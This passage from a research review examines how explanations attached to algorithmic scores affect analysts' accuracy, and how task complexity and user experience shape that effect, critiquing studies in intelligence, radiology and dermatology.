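| Prognostic | Future | Incomplete | High | Forecast whether a borrower will repay |

Much of intelligence analysis is inferential. Most of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche classify as inferential tested conversational assistants, so there is little evidence on how a score with an explanation affects this kind of work.

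In their review, Ziadeh and Knoche link prognostic tasks to automation bias, the tendency to accept an algorithm's recommendation over one's own judgement. They count nine studies that found this bias, most of them involving prognostic tasks, and four that did not. The count is unreliable because their list of nine includes one study twice and their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

A bigger problem is that the participants differed as well as the tasks. All four studies without automation bias tested people on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the answer, for example in judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers may have deferred because the future is uncertain, or because they wanted to finish quickly. Ziadeh and Knoche themselves think a lack of incentive was a large part of the cause, which fits the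 effect of the 50-cent bonus in the maze experiment.

Their comparison of data types is more useful for choosing an explanation. With text or images, the user can directly judge a passage or spot that the algorithm highlights. With a table of variables, the user can't see why a given value should lead to a given prediction. In their review, describing how the whole model works helped mainly in tasks that used tables. For text and images, it added work without improving performance. An analyst might therefore benefit from a description of the model when assessing a credit score, but probably not when reading an intercepted email with a sentence highlighted.

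The review cannot show how the amount of information changes the effect of explanations, because only one of the studies reported the number of variables, the usual measure. Researchers usually treat four variables as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high, but even twelve is few for analysts, whose datasets may contain hundreds.

Most studies did not report how clear-cut their cases were. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people may ignore explanations when a case is obvious and consult them when the evidence is mixed. Two experiments with the same task and algorithm could therefore reach different results if one included more borderline cases.

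### Which argument fits which tasks

The argument that explanations help by making outputs easier to check applies to tasks that are complex because there is a lot to search, provided that the explanation leads to evidence that can settle the question. The hard mazes meet both conditions, as would a task in which a risk score links to the one message, among 400, that raised it. If the explanation is a page of prose that the analyst has to match to the documents herself, checking is no longer easy and the benefit should disappear, as it did with the written directions.

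When a task is complex because the evidence is ambiguous, the experiment with biographies suggests that explanations will help little and may increase over-reliance. This fits the overload argument, but overload may not be the reason, since the biographies were short and the clinicians who saw more elaborate explanations did not report more mental demand. Analysts may be unable to tell a good reason from a bad one even when they have enough attention. In that case, they would need more evidence or an argument for the other side, rather than a shorter explanation.

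Many assessments involve both kinds of complexity. Suppose the message reads, "The delivery is on Friday." The link saves the analyst from reading the other 399 messages, but she still has to work out whether the delivery is drugs or furniture. If the system adds a note that "delivery" often refers to drugs in such cases, she may accept a reading that she cannot check. The screen could therefore improve her search while worsening her interpretation, and an experiment that scored only her final answer might find no effect.

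To separate these effects, researchers could give analysts case files with few or many documents, make the decisive evidence clear or ambiguous, and randomly add explanations. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations between explanations and either kind of complexity would take about 800 analysts if each worked at only one level of that complexity. About 200 would be enough if each worked at both levels and their scores at the two levels correlated at 0.5. That is still four times the number of analysts who used the agent in Anthropic's experiment.

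## How the effect depends on the analyst's experience

An analyst who has read the same gang's messages for five years may know what "The delivery is on Friday" means. She can check the system's note about drugs against that knowledge, while a new colleague has to accept or reject the note without it. So experience could change how an explanation affects an analyst's judgment, but researchers use "experience" to mean at least four different things.

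### Four kinds of experience

Suppose a fraud reviewer spent 20 years on insurance claims and moved to online purchases last month. She has long experience in the job but knows little about online purchases, such as how often customers send gifts. She may or may not be familiar with AI, which would help her understand that "address mismatch +30" is a fact about the model rather than the buyer. She may also consider herself an expert, regardless of how much she knows.

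Knowing the subject helps an analyst notice a poor reason for a score, and familiarity with AI helps her understand what kind of reason it is. How expert she considers herself affects whether she trusts her own view over the algorithm's. Years in the job are easier to record than these three things, but can be a poor guide to them.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared how 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have much less training in reading X-rays, diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists had practised for an average of 9.5 years and the others for 10.8, so measuring experience in years would have ranked the doctors with less training in the task as more experienced. Doctors who said they knew more about AI made more accurate diagnoses,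 whereas years of practice made no detectable difference. These two results concern overall accuracy, not how much explanations helped.

### What to expect from novices and veterans

Explanations might help novices more than experienced analysts because they supply knowledge that novices lack. For example, a new reviewer may not know that thieves often use day-old accounts until they read it in an explanation. But explanations might also mislead novices more, because novices can't recognise a bad reason.

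Experienced analysts might benefit from an explanation because they can check it against what they know, or they might gain nothing because they don't read it. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, draws on research about chess masters to argue that experts tend to recognise an answer while non-experts reason their way to it. An analyst who recognises the answer has little use for an explanation, and reading one may distract her.

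These predictions can all be true at once, because some concern correct outputs and others incorrect ones. In the invented example below, explanations make novices follow the algorithm more in every case, while veterans use them to catch some of its mistakes.

| Effect of the explanation (points) | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right outputs followed | +6 | +2 |
| Share of wrong outputs followed | +20 | −5 |
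| Accuracy, if the algorithm is right 90% of the time | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Accuracy, if the algorithm is right 70% of the time | −1.8 | +2.9 |

An experiment would show that explanations help novices more than veterans if it used the better algorithm, but that they harm novices and help veterans if it used the worse one, even though each group reacts the same way in both cases. A study of experience therefore has to include wrong outputs and report the results for them separately.

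### Intelligence professionals

Hood, a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), ran two sets of experiments as a fellow of the National Intelligence University. One set varied explanations and recruited only professionals. The other varied self-assessed expertise but included no explanations.

In the first experiment with professionals, Hood asked 75 imagery analysts to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. The 47 who finished averaged eight years' experience. Some saw only the AI's count, which Hood calls low explainability and which is in effect an output-only condition. Others saw counts from six different models, with a large table of statistics and instructions for working out which model fitted best. Hood calls this high explainability.

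Analysts with the table were off by an average of 3.9 cars, compared with 6.1 for analysts with the single number (p = 0.03). This is one of the few results in which an explanation made working intelligence analysts more accurate. But Hood used no AI and drew each recommendation at random from a range centred on the right answer, so the table can't have helped by showing how an AI had counted.

The analysts with the table did not follow the recommendation more closely (p = 0.26), and Hood found no difference in how engaged they were. The six counts may have helped because they differed. On the sample screen they were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24, from which anyone could infer that the image was difficult for the software. If so, a plain warning of uncertainty might have worked as well as the table.

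In the second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA counted the errors in written passages. Half could choose between the two formats, and Hood assigned a format to the rest. Hood again reports fewer mistakes with the fuller format, an average of 3.30 compared with 3.90 (p = 0.008). However, the monograph gives the same two averages for how much participants felt they had relied on the AI, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

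Participants who could choose a format did as well with either one as those who had to use the fuller one. Hood found a significant interaction between choice and format (p = 0.003). However, 55 of the 62 people with a choice finished the task, compared with 28 of the 62 without one. Those who finished may have been more patient or skilled, which could have affected the comparison. People with a choice also picked the format that suited them, and about two-thirds picked the single number.

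Hood concludes that experts engaged only grudgingly with the more elaborate output. The statistics from the car-counting experiment suggest the opposite, since analysts disliked the AI less when they had the table. The results are some evidence that experienced professionals can benefit from a fuller display, but neither experiment included novices, so we can't tell whether professionals benefit more or less than beginners. Hood could have compared newer and more experienced analysts within the sample, but with 47 people, the comparison would have detected only a very large difference in the effect.

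### Feeling like an expert

The other set of experiments did compare two levels of expertise, but the difference was created only minutes before the task. Hood recruited 103 people online, and later another 157, to play film executives. They looked at posters for invented films and decided which to produce, with advice from an AI called Artemis. Beforehand, everyone read some tips and took a test, but only half were given tips that covered the test questions. In the first experiment, people in this half rated their own expertise at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for the others.

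The AI, Artemis, gave its advice either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). For some participants, the format changed between the practice round and the real task. People who felt like experts hardly reacted to the change, while those who did not accepted more of the advice after it. This increase is surprising because an unexpected change might look like a fault and reduce trust. Hood suggests that people who doubted their own understanding relied on the AI more when its advice stood out.

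Hood tested the difference between the groups directly. For the first experiment, it reports a p-value of 0.07 for the interaction and calls it significant. The reported test statistic (F = 4.01) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The second experiment found the same pattern, which makes it more credible.

Hood randomly assigned which participants were made to feel like experts, so differences in age, training or talent cannot explain the result. Few studies of experience have this advantage. But the task had no right answers, because participants earned money by agreeing with the majority, and feeling like an expert is not the same as knowing the subject. For explanations, the result is mainly a warning that adding one also changes the screen, and that change alone may lead people who doubt themselves to follow the algorithm more.

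### Doctors reading X-rays

Larger studies in medicine have compared experts with non-experts, though they did not study analysts. Gaube and colleagues gave each doctor eight patients' X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and analysed six of the cases. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. A radiologist prepared all of the advice, but half of the doctors believed that it came from an AI and half that it came from a radiologist.

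The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors who were not radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-experts benefited considerably. Their statistical model did not test whether the arrows helped one group more, so they infer the contrast from one significant and one non-significant result. The difference between the two gains is 2.3 points, and a rough calculation from the p-values gives a margin of error from about −5 to 9 points, so the arrows may have helped both groups equally or helped radiologists more.

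The radiologists also had less room to improve. Gaube and colleagues suspect this mattered, since the arrows substantially helped even radiologists on the hardest X-ray. If an explanation raised novices' accuracy from 80% to 86% and veterans' from 90% to 93%, novices would gain twice as many percentage points, but both groups would make 30% fewer mistakes. Whether novices benefit more would then depend on the measure used.

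A more serious limit is that the advice was always right, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if it matched the advice. A doctor who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The experiment can therefore show that explanations lead non-experts to accept good advice, but not what happens when the advice is bad. In an earlier experiment by the same team, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice.

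### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did include wrong advice. They asked 623 lay people to judge 12 pictures each, saying whether the skin mark was melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten pictures and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written rationale from a language model. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help.

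| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was right and lowered it by between six and seven when the AI was wrong. The extra harm from wrong advice was significant (p = 0.035). Because the AI was right five times out of six, accuracy over all pictures was still slightly higher with the rationale, but not significantly. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, the rationale would lower their overall accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

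Lay people were also poor judges of the rationales. When the AI was right, the advantage of a rationale over a heatmap or similar images was most noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated low in quality. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the study, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This fits the prediction that explanations hurt novices because novices can't spot bad ones.

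The 153 primary care doctors in the study had a much harder task because they had to type in up to three diagnoses for each picture, without options to choose from. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a written rationale raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.27). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the version that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

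Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the doctors resilient, but the figures are weak evidence for this because the doctors' accuracy was already low. A doctor whose own diagnosis is wrong can switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate. Lay people started at about 70%, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy much more.

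*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely, with clinical training". But lay people and doctors did different tasks. Xu and colleagues say the two experiments are not directly comparable, so they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students.

For this comparison, Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Students were deferential more often than doctors (p = 0.037), and expertise in skin disease also made a difference (p = 0.005). The comparison pooled all the versions of the AI, so it concerns deference to AI in general. The main results include no test of whether explanations affected students and doctors differently.

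The measure can also count ignorance as deference, so students could appear more deferential simply because they know less dermatology. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of misdiagnosing both of two cases where the AI is wrong, and would then count as deferential. For a student who also ignored the AI but diagnosed only 5% of cases correctly, the chance would be 90%.

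Of all the versions, written rationales had the highest share of deferential people among lay participants and the lowest among doctors. This is consistent with expertise protecting people from persuasive prose, but the differences between rationales and the other versions were not significant in either group. The protection may also depend on timing. When doctors saw the AI's suggestion and rationale before making their own diagnosis, the share of deferential doctors was 19 points higher than when they diagnosed first, the largest rise for any version. The estimate is rough because each condition had only about 19 doctors, but it is another reason for analysts to record their own view before they read the algorithm's.

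The rationales may have helped doctors in one respect, as their confidence matched their accuracy better with AI advice and a rationale than without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08, p = 0.018). But the improvement could have come from the advice itself rather than the rationale.

### When experts check and still go wrong

The case for giving explanations to experienced analysts depends on their ability to check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when experienced people check. They built a system that answers questions by searching medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites its sources. They recruited 46 doctors in dermatology, 33 of whom had worked for at least four years since their residency. For each of 16 questions, the doctors answered alone, read the system's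 answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their ratings were a useful test of whether the system was right. It was right about 93% of the time when most raters found at least one supporting citation, and 66% of the time otherwise.

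Checking the citations sometimes misled doctors. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer 23 times out of 25 when they saw no support for the system's answer in the citations, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. So the doctors in the second group who changed their minds did so after checking the evidence and misjudging it, rather than deferring blindly.

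Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether a citation looked supportive, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The experiment also had no output-only condition and almost no beginners, so it can't show what the citations added or whether beginners would have done worse. But it does weaken the assumption that experts won't be misled because they can open the source. An intelligence analyst with ten years' experience may open a cited intercepted message, read it carefully and still see support for a conclusion it does not justify.

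### Thinking style instead of experience

Two analysts with the same training may still differ in how carefully they think. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm’s inner workings and analytic thinking*, Pinzger (2025) tested whether thinking style changes the effect of process transparency. Participants predicted sales after receiving advice from a product manager and from a data scientist who used an algorithm. Some could read how the algorithm processed data. Pinzger also used a priming task meant to put people temporarily into either an analytic or an intuitive frame of mind.

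Pinzger tested directly whether transparency increased reliance more in the analytic group, as it should if it works mainly on people who think it through, and found no such interaction. A supplementary analysis showed a "joint effect" of transparency and analytic thinking on reliance, but two separate influences can add up to a joint effect without interacting. In a second experiment that compared three amounts of information about the algorithm, more information raised reliance only up to a point.

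Pinzger measured how much weight people gave the algorithm, but not whether their forecasts improved. Analytic thinkers tended to see the algorithm as more credible, and their reliance on it was more closely linked to how credible they found it. Intuitive thinkers seemed to decide largely without regard to credibility. An explanation that makes a poor algorithm look competent might therefore mislead analytic thinkers more.

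### Whether novices or veterans gain more

Neither experienced nor inexperienced people consistently benefit more from explanations. The arrows on X-rays helped non-specialists slightly more than radiologists. The heatmaps of circuit boards that Senoner and colleagues tested helped factory workers slightly more (7.7 points) than people with no inspection experience (6.3 points), though in separate experiments. At MIT Solve, experts and non-experts reacted to written rationales in much the same way. Differences this small could be due to chance.

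Other studies account for experience without testing whether the effect of explanations depends on it. Senoner and colleagues adjusted their results for the radiologists' tenure, and the heatmaps still improved performance. This rules out longer tenure as the only reason one group did better, but it does not show that new and senior radiologists gained equally. Similarly, Spitzer and Hendriks (2026) write in their summary of the radiology experiment with step-by-step reasons that its findings were robust for general and specialised radiologists, but the effect could still be larger in one group than in the other.

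The best-supported result is that written rationales made lay people follow an AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Knowledge of the subject plausibly weakens this effect, since people need some knowledge to recognise a bad reason. But the doctors who seemed to resist bad advice had low accuracy to begin with, so it had little room to fall, and citations led experienced dermatologists to give up correct answers. It is therefore risky to assume that experienced analysts need no protection from a persuasive explanation. There is even less evidence that years in the job weaken the effect than that knowledge of the subject does.

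Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so differences between veteran and new analysts may have other causes. Veterans are also older, and those who stayed may have been good at the work from the start. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by giving the same analysts cases inside and outside their subject. For example, specialists in shipping and in cyber threats could each assess both kinds of case, some with explanations and some without, using an algorithm that is sometimes wrong. Each analyst would be an expert on half of the cases and a novice on the rest, while their years in the job, familiarity with AI and habits of thought stayed the same.
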